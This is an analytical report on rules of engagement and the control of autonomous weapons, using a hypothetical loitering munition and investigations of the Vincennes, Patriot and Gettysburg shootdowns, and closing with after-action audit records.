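A wide review could have removed most of the danger to the village in the Plover's search box. The radars are mounted on trucks, so reviewers who worked through realistic scenarios would have realized that the enemy might drive one into a village after launch. They could have forbidden any search box that included an inhabited place or a margin around it for the blast. The colonel would then have had to cut the southern corner out of the box, and the Plover couldn't have attacked a radar that moved into the village. This condition would have reduced the danger even if the colonel hadn't considered that a radar might move.

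The condition wouldn't protect families camping in a field if the staff didn't know they were there. It would also forbid some attacks that the law allows, and an enemy who learned of it could protect all its radars by parking them in villages. Sooner or later a commander would ask for an exception, perhaps because sixty aircrew were about to fly past such a radar. If the reviewers hadn't allowed exceptions, the bombers would have to turn back or the commander would have to use another weapon. If they had, someone would have to weigh the lives of the aircrew against those of the villagers that night, and the reviewers could only have decided in advance who that should be.

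## What rules of engagement and commanders' orders control

Armed forces use their rules of engagement to decide who may authorize a strike like the one on a radar in a village. Governments write these rules partly to keep troops within the law and partly for political and military reasons, so a rule can forbid a lawful attack, such as one close to a neutral country's border.

In the United States, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues standing rules with the secretary of defense's approval. These rules cover self-defense and list further measures that commanders can request for a particular operation. Operations staff and lawyers usually draft the request and send it up the chain of command. Depending on the measure, the president, the secretary, or a regional or lower commander decides. Each headquarters passes the rules down and may tighten them, but it can't loosen them without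 higher approval. In NATO, the member governments jointly approve the rules for an operation, and each may restrict its own troops further.

American commanders may generally use any lawful weapon or tactic that no rule restricts, while NATO forces generally need a rule that permits the force they want to use, except in self-defense. If no rule covered strikes like the Plover's, an American colonel could order one, but a colonel under NATO command would probably have to ask for permission first.

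Rules of engagement may be condensed onto a card for soldiers. The card that American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 required "positive identification" before firing, which it defined as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military target. Soldiers who weren't sure had to ask their next higher commander.

For planned strikes, the rank of the officer who must approve the attack often rises with the number of civilians planners expect it to kill.

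### Weapons hold, tight and free

Most rules of engagement are secret, but armies publish the terms they use in air defense. A commander gives missile and gun crews one of three weapons control statuses. The status applies to a specific area and period, and sometimes only to one class of aircraft, so helicopters may be under one status and jets under another.

| Status | Aircraft identified as hostile | Unidentified aircraft |
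|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Crew may fire | Crew may fire |
| Weapons tight | Crew may fire | Crew may not fire |
| Weapons hold | Crew may fire only on a formal order | Crew may fire only on a formal order |

Crews may defend themselves under any status.

Weapons tight and weapons free differ only in how they treat aircraft that nobody can identify. Suppose 40 aircraft cross the area in an hour. The crews identify 25 as friendly and ten as hostile, which leaves five unidentified. Two of those five are friendly aircraft with broken transponders. Under weapons tight, the crews may fire only at the ten hostile aircraft. Under weapons free, they may also fire at the five unidentified ones, including the two that are friendly. A commander who changes the status to "free" accepts that risk, perhaps because the other three could destroy an airfield. This decision takes judgment, but the commander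 makes it once for all the aircraft that will cross.

A status is also easy to program, and a Patriot missile battery in its automatic mode can fire without a person deciding on each target. But separate criteria define "hostile", such as speed, direction and whether the aircraft answers an electronic challenge. The status also sets no minimum time for examining a doubtful case, so a crew obeys "weapons tight" whether it studies a track for a minute before firing or accepts the computer's label at once.

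A commander can also change the status during a battle. Crews on the ground can comply within seconds, but nobody can transmit the change to the Plovers after launch.

### From an order to the Plover's settings

The colonel's order for the four Plovers has to become numbers that a lieutenant can enter. Suppose it contains the seven terms below.

| Term of the order | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
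| Attack one type of air-defense radar | One entry from a menu of radar signals | The machine |
| Stay inside the box and at least two kilometers from any town | Coordinates of the corners | The machine |
| Strike only between 02:00 and 02:40 | Start time and self-destruct time | The machine |
| Make no more than four strikes | Four munitions with one warhead each | The machine |
| Look for civilians first, in photographs less than 12 hours old | None | Paper only |
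| Cancel if the bombers turn back | None | Paper only, and impossible after launch |
| Don't strike a radar that has moved next to houses | None | Nobody can check once contact is lost |

People must still work out and enter the terms that the machine enforces. Suppose a town begins 1.2 kilometers beyond the northern edge of the box. To keep the Plover two kilometers from the town, the staff must move that edge 800 meters south. If the Plover's navigation can be off by 500 meters, they should move it 1.3 kilometers, which removes 26 of the box's 300 square kilometers. The lieutenant must then enter the new line correctly, because the Plover will follow it even if two digits are swapped.

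The staff must also decide what the order's words cover. The village in the southern corner may not count as a "town". If the rules of engagement don't define the word, the colonel has to choose between a strict reading, which would exclude the village, and a loose one.

A unit can obey the written rule about photographs without achieving much. If the reconnaissance aircraft took its pictures at 15:00, they are 11 hours old at launch and meet the limit, but they don't show a family that arrived at 18:00. Engineers could partly mechanize the rule by designing the launch equipment so that it won't arm a Plover until someone enters the time of the latest photograph. That would catch a crew that forgot, but a crew could also enter a time without looking at the picture.

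Suppose these Plovers report their positions by radio until 02:12, when jamming cuts them off. From then on, nobody can check whether a radar has moved next to houses or whether the Plovers are staying within the limits they enforce. If the jamming also blocks satellite navigation, a Plover has to estimate its own position, and the estimate drifts. With an error of one kilometer instead of 500 meters, it could dive on a radar outside the box, only 1.5 kilometers from the town, while its computer still placed the radar inside.

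The identification requirement changes most when an order becomes a weapon setting. A soldier with the 2003 card looked at something and asked whether it was a legitimate target. At 02:05 the lieutenant has nothing to look at, so he specifies a signal for the Plover to match later. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that this leaves the legal duty to verify targets unfinished. An operator who has picked the target can complete every part of that duty before launch, but if the weapon will pick the target, nobody can complete every part at activation. The article cites the Pentagon's law of war manual, which requires confirmation that the object of an attack is the intended target. The American reply would be that the colonel has verified in advance that anything with this signal in this box is a military radar, which is plausible for radars but much less so for trucks.

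### What the rules leave out

Rules of engagement mainly set permissions. If a rule requires a general's approval for an attack near a town, the general can comply by studying the map for an hour or by saying yes on the telephone in ten seconds.

Some rules come closer to requiring thought. A commander can order staff to watch a building for two days before a strike, to confirm a target from two independent sources, or to consult a lawyer. Careful people would take these steps anyway, and requiring them makes a thoughtless attack less likely. But staff can go through the steps mechanically, and in a fast-moving battle a commander may have good reason to waive the slowest ones.

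Keeping rules of engagement secret stops enemies from exploiting them, but outsiders then can't tell whether a government has strict rules for an autonomous weapon, or any at all.

### Semi-autonomous by doctrine

Procedure matters even more when a weapon could select its own targets but its users have orders not to let it. Just Security points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

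Suppose the army buys a Plover with a camera and a video link. It finds vehicles, ranks them and waits for the lieutenant to press a button before it dives. If its menu includes an option to skip the button, it has an autonomous mode, and the American directive requires a senior review even if the army never plans to use that option. If the manufacturer leaves the option out, the service can class the weapon as semi-autonomous and avoid the review. The software in the two versions may be almost identical, and an update could add the option later. (An update that did so would bring the weapon back under the review.)

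A Plover with no button is a harder case. The service might declare that it will send this weapon only against particular radars that staff have picked from photographs. Because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to engage, the service could argue that this Plover is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The main safeguard against a unit sending it to search 300 square kilometers for targets would then be an instruction, backed by the duty in paragraph 2.12 to keep exempt weapons within their exemption.

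The exemption doesn't remove every check. The directive's scope, which the think tank CNAS (2023) reproduces with commentary, includes the testing and use of semi-autonomous weapons and guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". Testers, lawyers and commanders would still have duties, but the three senior officials would not review the weapon.

In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the United States explained that it classifies weapons this way because what matters most is whether people rely on the weapon to select and engage targets. If the lieutenant always picks the radar, the Plover's ability to pick one itself does no harm.

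That is reasonable as long as units follow the procedure, but in war they have strong reasons to drop it. CSIS reports that a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike mission takes three to six people to hit a target with one small drone, and that most unmanned systems become scrap if jamming breaks the link to the operator. A commander who loses half a unit's drones this way will want drones that lose their link to finish the attack on their own.

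It can also be hard to establish afterwards how a unit used such a weapon. STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 drone, says that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. According to Just Security, a 2021 UN report described the drone's potential use as an autonomous weapon against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous because it was used there without a data connection, but STM disputes that conclusion.

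The UN expert group on these weapons in Geneva chose a different test. On September 4, 2026, it adopted a report that characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. According to the UN transcript of that day's session, the group's chair said that neither the weapon's design purpose nor its primary function matters, and that the group had considered proposals based on them but adopted none. By this test, a Plover that can hunt for radars is autonomous regardless of what its manual forbids.

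A capability test makes it harder to escape review by changing the manual, but it may cover too much. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that the test, read literally, could include separate sensors and computers simply because they can contribute to an attack. States might then have to review equipment that isn't a weapon.

Targeting software is a problem for both approaches. An operator may "select" a target by accepting the first item on a computer-generated list. The software can't count as the operator, as the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) notes, but the person who clicks "accept" can, however briefly they looked. CSIS wants the Pentagon to count such software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would solve part of the problem, but it wouldn't cover software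 that requires an operator to accept each target.

### Commanders' discretion and fixed limits

Commanders have good reasons to want to set the limits themselves. They usually know more about the battle than officials or diplomats do, and conditions change. If the bombers are running 20 minutes late, the colonel can set a longer limit before launching the Plovers, whereas a fixed limit of 40 minutes might leave the aircraft exposed. The right limit also depends on the place, since 40 minutes is needlessly short over an empty sea and may be far too long over a busy highway. And an enemy can exploit a published limit. Radar crews who knew that every Plover destroys itself after 40 minutes could switch off their radars until that time had passed.

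Russia takes a similar view about governments. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for a treaty conference, its delegate said that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its specific forms and methods. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the statement.

Commanders also answer for the results, which should make them careful, but this is less reassuring when the weapon chooses what to hit. In Just Security's example, drones are sent to attack a tank formation, which then scatters. If the drones go on to break the law, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible.

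The ICRC wants a treaty that sets fixed limits on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and all those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also require effective human supervision and a way to intervene or deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct mechanism where necessary.

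The practical part of the argument for this is that commanders have more possible strikes to foresee as the area and time grow. The colonel's original box covers 300 square kilometers for two-thirds of an hour, or 200 square kilometer-hours. A munition that searched 3,000 square kilometers for nine hours would cover 27,000, or 135 times as much.

Fixed limits also hold when a commander is tired, hurried or losing, which is when a limit that the commander can lift is least useful.

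The ICRC also cites the history of anti-personnel mines, which it regards as simple autonomous weapons. States first tried to control them through restrictions and precautions, and later moved to a full ban. The comparison is imperfect, because a mine can stay active for decades and the Plover for 40 minutes, but that difference supports limits on duration. Armed forces already accept some limits. The ICRC notes that many autonomous weapons are fixed in place and that some forces put up barriers to keep civilians out.

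The ICRC's proposal would prohibit using an autonomous weapon in any area that contains a village, even to protect bombers, so governments that expect to fight near towns have reason to resist it. A treaty with looser outer limits could leave commanders to choose within them, much as a general's rules leave choices to a colonel. A careless commander could still select the largest permitted area without looking at a map, but the treaty would limit its size.

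### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

The expert group worked from a draft that became weaker on human control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the version of November 2024 included a prohibition on using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), such judgment was "needed" to ensure lawful use, and states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. These included:

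- a human assessment of legal obligations, under a responsible chain of command
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a defined perimeter, with use only against military objects
- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct mechanism

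This list contained no numbers. The Plover could meet nearly all of these measures, because it has a target menu, a box, a timer, one warhead and a self-destruct mechanism, but the colonel would still choose the size of the box and how long the timer ran. In this respect the draft was closer to ordinary rules of engagement than to the limits the ICRC wants. It went further than most rules by requiring a human assessment, but it didn't specify how thorough the assessment must be.

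The ICRC (2026) nevertheless welcomed the next draft in August, including its measures on human judgment and control, as practical guidance. In a paper on the same negotiations, it called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for treaty talks but asked for additions.

Delegations were still rewriting the paragraphs on the human role in the last two days of the September session. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he had removed another paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall", which implied a treaty, and "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria's delegate said the removed paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. The December draft had told states not to make or acquire weapons that can't be used lawfully.

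The report the group adopted on September 4 still requires control and human judgment. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, so the December wording isn't a reliable guide to what governments finally agreed. Governments also interpret the result differently. Just before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

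The parties then met for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on November 21, 2026. A majority wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

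Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the last night from a treaty supporter's point of view. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

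The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. JURIST reports that the parties will wait until the drafting is finished to decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The mandate doesn't commit the parties to any limit on targets, duration, area or scale, and a single government can still block the final text.

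## Three shootdowns and what investigators learned from them

When a weapon hits the wrong target, investigators can reconstruct the engagement from recordings, orders and interviews. Their reports are some of the best public evidence of how crews use highly automated weapons in combat. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet over the Red Sea in December 2024.

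Both cruisers used Aegis, the US Navy's system of radars, computers and missiles for air defense. The United States fielded Aegis and Patriot long before it created the senior review in 2012. Both systems protect ships, troops or bases with a crew at the controls, and neither hunts for targets as the Plover does. A person seems to have decided to fire in all but one of these engagements.

| Aircraft | What the crew or the computer took it for | How the missile came to be launched | Deaths |
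|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | An Iranian F-14 fighter | The captain ordered it | 290 |
| British Tornado, March 2003 | A missile that homes in on radars | The crew launched it, relying on the computer's classification | 2 |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | A ballistic missile | The system launched it once a launcher was ready | 1 |
| US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | An anti-ship cruise missile | The captain decided to engage | 0 |

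No government appears to have published an inquiry from 2025 or 2026 into an attack in which an autonomous weapon chose the wrong target by itself.

### A climbing airliner

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, at 10:17 a.m. on July 3, 1988. The data tapes from the Vincennes, as summarized in Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, show that the airliner kept a nearly constant heading, climbed steadily and continuously transmitted the same identification code, in a mode that civilian aircraft use.

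The crew in the ship's combat information center, where officers direct its weapons, instead reported a signal in a different mode, with a code they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Some also reported that the aircraft was descending. The recorders had picked up no such signal, and data and testimony from another American warship, USS Sides, support the tapes. The crew of the Sides had identified the aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes launched its missiles.

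The Pentagon's first public account was wrong too. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced with what Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation later established. Crowe had said the plane was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was flying at 400 to 475 miles per hour, was climbing at 10,000 feet, and had stayed inside the corridor. Each error made the airliner look more like an attacking fighter. Without the recordings, investigators would have had to choose between the memories of two crews.

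Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported, based on leaked findings, that sailors under the pressure of combat had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to Captain Will Rogers III, who ordered the launch of two missiles. Rogers made a judgment that might have seemed reasonable to someone who knew only what the crew had told him, but the mistake had occurred before the information reached him.

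It's harder to say whether this was a failure of people or of design. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that the mistakes did not come from negligence and that nobody would be disciplined. When Carlucci approved the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), he told the regional command to withdraw an administrative censure. But he expected the Navy to test operators psychologically for combat and to modify the displays that give them critical information about approaching targets, which suggests that officials thought the displays were inadequate. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, argues that flaws in procurement and software development contributed to the Vincennes disaster.

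Aegis would have scored well for this engagement in a trial that measured only how accurately it tracks aircraft. To find the fault, testers would have had to compare what a frightened crew said with what its screens showed. The experiments on automation bias studied people who accept a machine's wrong answer, whereas the Vincennes crew had correct data and reported something different.

### The Tornado that didn't answer

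On the night of March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming directly toward the crew. The crew had about a minute to decide what to do. They queried the aircraft electronically, got no reply and fired.

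The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Patriot's computer had correctly applied its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, but the criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Testers could have found this design fault by flying friendly jets down toward a base near a Patriot battery.

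The condition of this particular aircraft and battery also contributed to the shootdown. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a radio query to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. Ground crew found the Tornado's encrypted IFF working before engine start, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation is a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

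The battery could also have asked for a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery, and knew little about the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was working on its own, not that it was selecting its own targets.

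If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced recognizing generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the self-defense rules, but it counted those rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. Checking only whether the crew had complied with the rules would not have revealed this problem.

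### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted another check before a Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could pick a target but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's human-factors study of the 2003 losses.

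Less than two weeks after the Tornado was lost, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under the battalion were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

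On this account, nobody decided to fire, even though trained people were supervising the system at two levels. To see this, an investigator has to know which mode the batteries were in and ask the director what the order to ready the launchers was supposed to do. In the written record alone, that order, followed seconds later by a launch, could easily look like a decision to engage.

The commanders' fix also contributed to the second loss. They had added a human step to prevent hasty shots, but under pressure that step triggered one. Reviewers could not have assessed this arrangement before Patriot was fielded, because commanders improvised it during the war.

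The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, there was enough evidence after the launch to have stopped the missile. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army taught them. Both could be right, because information can be available somewhere in a headquarters without anyone having time to put it together. A Washington Post article from December 2004, preserved in the AI Incident Database, says the investigation traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. The report took more than 20 months to come out because the general in charge of US Central Command asked for a review of its findings.

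### What the Army knew before 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it would not encounter airliners or friendly jets. Hawley took part in studies from the late 1970s that found the mode unsuitable against conventional aircraft. These pre-fielding studies got the central question right, and when the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

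In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for a person to manage each engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. The Army came home confident in automatic mode, then cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 losses, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

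The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the defense secretary, found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. The board also judged Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for this war. It would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Even a low error rate is dangerous when nearly everything in view is something the weapon shouldn't hit, as with the camera-equipped Plover on the road far behind the front.

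Patriot also engaged all nine missiles, as the Army had sent it to do, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. Even Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to control every shot. The objection is to using the same mode with lightly trained crews when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

Studies and exercises had already caught several of Patriot's faults, but the Army didn't act on them. Hawley adds that similar incidents occurred in later operational tests of software upgrades, particularly when a test departed from its script. After 2003, the Army added oversight of decisions to engage and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen their training.

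The Defense Science Board had all the official inquiries available to it, but warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents. Its full report is classified.

### The Gettysburg and its own carrier's jets

The cruiser Gettysburg was the air-defense command ship for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose jets struck Houthi targets in Yemen on December 21, 2024. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Late that night, the cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged two returning F/A-18s as unknown, then misidentified them as anti-ship missiles and fired on both. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile arrived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The ship also tracked a third jet but did not fire at it.

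The Navy published its investigation a year later, with large parts blacked out. Its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people didn't speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong. The summary doesn't mention the equipment.

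Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the 152-page report, says that the ship's IFF had been failing for weeks and that Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening. According to The Washington Times' account (2025), the crew changed shifts while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know that the IFF was malfunctioning. When they saw unknown contacts on their screens, they had no reason to suspect that friendly aircraft could look like that.

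The design was partly at fault. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a Navy officer as saying that the problem with how Aegis worked with IFF "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Liberty Nation's *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem*, an opinion article, quotes a statement that the Gettysburg had fired a missile and intercepted its target in 2024 with updated combat software. That test showed that the ship could hit a target, but it would reveal little about whether the crew could recognize their own carrier's jets when the IFF was faulty.

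Planning and training were also poor. The cruiser spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the strike group whose air defense it commanded, and it took no part in planning that day's strikes. A plan for the air wing's part in air defense had not reached every unit, and the commander responsible for air and missile defense had not fully approved it.

Even so, the investigators mostly blamed the captain's judgment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes their conclusion that the decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and reports that they found the crew too reliant on information from the ship's systems. They thought several pieces of information should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports their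 findings that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot.

That last standard is demanding, since the two launches came within about a minute of each other. But confusion continued after the second launch. Someone had already called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also accepted some responsibility, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from worn equipment and an inexperienced strike group.

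In 1988 the Pentagon found no negligence on the Vincennes, although the crew had misreported what their instruments correctly showed. In the investigation it released in 2025, the Navy blamed the captain of the Gettysburg even though the ship's instruments were misleading. The difference may reflect how much other information the Gettysburg's captain had, or changed expectations. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the Navy redacted many of the investigators' conclusions, the names of those it held responsible, and any punishments.

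### What better testing could have caught

Investigators could learn some of these facts only from the engagements. No trial before fielding could have shown that a battery in Kuwait lacked its IFF codes, that a tactical director meant only "get ready", or that the Gettysburg's new shift hadn't heard about the broken equipment. These facts were decisive, and all concerned what particular people knew and did.

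A defender of pre-fielding reviews could reply that the underlying faults had existed for years. The Patriot's broad criteria and the Aegis software problem affected every battery or ship that used them. If testers had found and fixed these faults, the people on duty would have faced an easier decision, or none at all. This reply is largely right, so governments shouldn't wait for a disaster to find such faults.

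But testers have to know what to look for. The two Patriot losses amount to about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. By the rule of three, testers would need about 60,000 independent passes by friendly aircraft, all without a mistake, to show that the rate was that low. That is too many to fly in a live test. Simulators can present missiles and friendly aircraft in realistic numbers, but only in situations that someone has thought to program. A much smaller trial would have exposed the Tornado problem if its designers had suspected that a descending jet with a failed IFF could look like a missile.

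Specialists may be better at suspecting such problems than this suggests. Hawley says human-factors researchers can predict very well what kinds of error a system will produce, but only very weakly when and how often they will occur. If so, a good review could have warned the Army that a Patriot crew would someday trust a false classification.

### Why inquiries are a biased sample

By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The system looks much safer when measured by flights, with one loss per 20,000. Both figures are accurate, but the share of engagements matters more to a general deciding whether to trust the next launch, while the loss rate per flight matters more to a pilot deciding whether to fly home past a battery.

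Neither figure shows how often crews exercised good judgment. Suppose Patriot computers misclassified 100 friendly aircraft during the war and crews caught 98 of the mistakes, or the computers misclassified only two and crews caught neither. Either way, there would be two shootdowns to investigate, because investigators examine only the aircraft that missiles hit. These cases therefore don't show that crews usually defer to the machine, or that automated air defense is worse than the alternatives. By the time of the Gettysburg incident, the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times, and the public has detailed accounts of very few of the Navy's responses.

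Bad decisions also go unnoticed when they do no harm. The Army did not examine the near misses of 1991 as seriously as it examined the losses of 2003. If it had, it might have seen the danger 12 years earlier. This is one reason to audit engagements that nobody has complained about.

Who is hit also affects whether an attack is investigated and what evidence investigators have. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, and an allied government that wanted answers. All four aircrew in the jets the Gettysburg fired at survived and could describe the approaching missiles. The pilot of the lost jet shared an account with squadron mates, and a third party posted it on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be fixing the problem or taking responsibility. The loss of an airliner with 290 people on board was bound to be noticed around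 the world. If a Plover struck a radar beside an occupied house in enemy territory, its onboard data would be lost, and witnesses would have no way to report the strike to the colonel's headquarters.

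## What an after-action audit can and cannot show

The commander who launched a Plover over a highway without opening the intelligence summary hit an enemy radar and harmed no civilians. Armed forces check attacks afterwards in several ways, but most would not reveal that the summary went unopened. In a battle damage assessment, analysts estimate what a strike destroyed and whether it achieved its purpose, so they would record this one as a success. A unit files an incident report when someone notices a malfunction or an unexpected result, and nobody did. *Whose perception of justice?*, an article in the ICRC's journal, points out that states must investigate possible violations of the law of war. But an investigation starts from a suspicion about a particular event, and nothing about this attack looked like a violation.

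An after-action audit is a systematic check of engagement records against set criteria, whether or not anyone has reported harm. Auditors pick some attacks because something looks odd and others at random. If they picked the highway attack, they could see from the computer's log that nobody had opened the summary.

Some armed forces already have part of what an after-action audit requires. As of 2020, Dutch forces filed a report after each use of a weapon, even when nothing went wrong, and sent it through the military police to the public prosecution service. But the unit is reporting on itself, so the report becomes an audit only if someone else checks it against the underlying data.

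### What the record of one engagement must hold

Suppose the Plover that dived on a radar at 02:31 on the night of the air raid had transmitted its sensor data until it exploded. Auditors would need eight kinds of information.

| Item | Example from the 02:31 strike | What auditors do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 4.2, installed nine days earlier | Check whether officials approved this version |
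| Settings | Radar type, corners of the box, start and self-destruct times | Compare them with the approval and the order |
| Sensor data | Eleven seconds of radar signal, with the Plover's position | Check what it dived on |
| Classification and confidence | "Air-defense radar, 0.91" | See how clear the match was |
| What people saw | Photograph, map, estimate of civilian harm, messages | Work out what they could have known |
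| Who authorized what, and when | Colonel signed at 23:40, lieutenant launched at 02:05 | Identify who decided and how long they had |
| Chances to abort | Any time before 02:05, none afterwards | See whether anyone could have acted on late news |
| Outcome | Wrecked radar truck, 600 meters from the nearest house | Compare it with what the staff expected |

The confidence score is the software's own rating of its target identification. A score of 91% can be read as a 91% chance of being right only if testers have checked that identifications with similar scores are right about that often.

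Most of these items appear in existing proposals. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who works on arms control, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons and requires records proving that a human controlled each attack by a remotely operated weapon. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he proposes that forces store the video and data shown on the operator's screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the responsible operator and commander. A bill before the US Senate, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require enough data on target selection and operators' actions to allow a review after the engagement.

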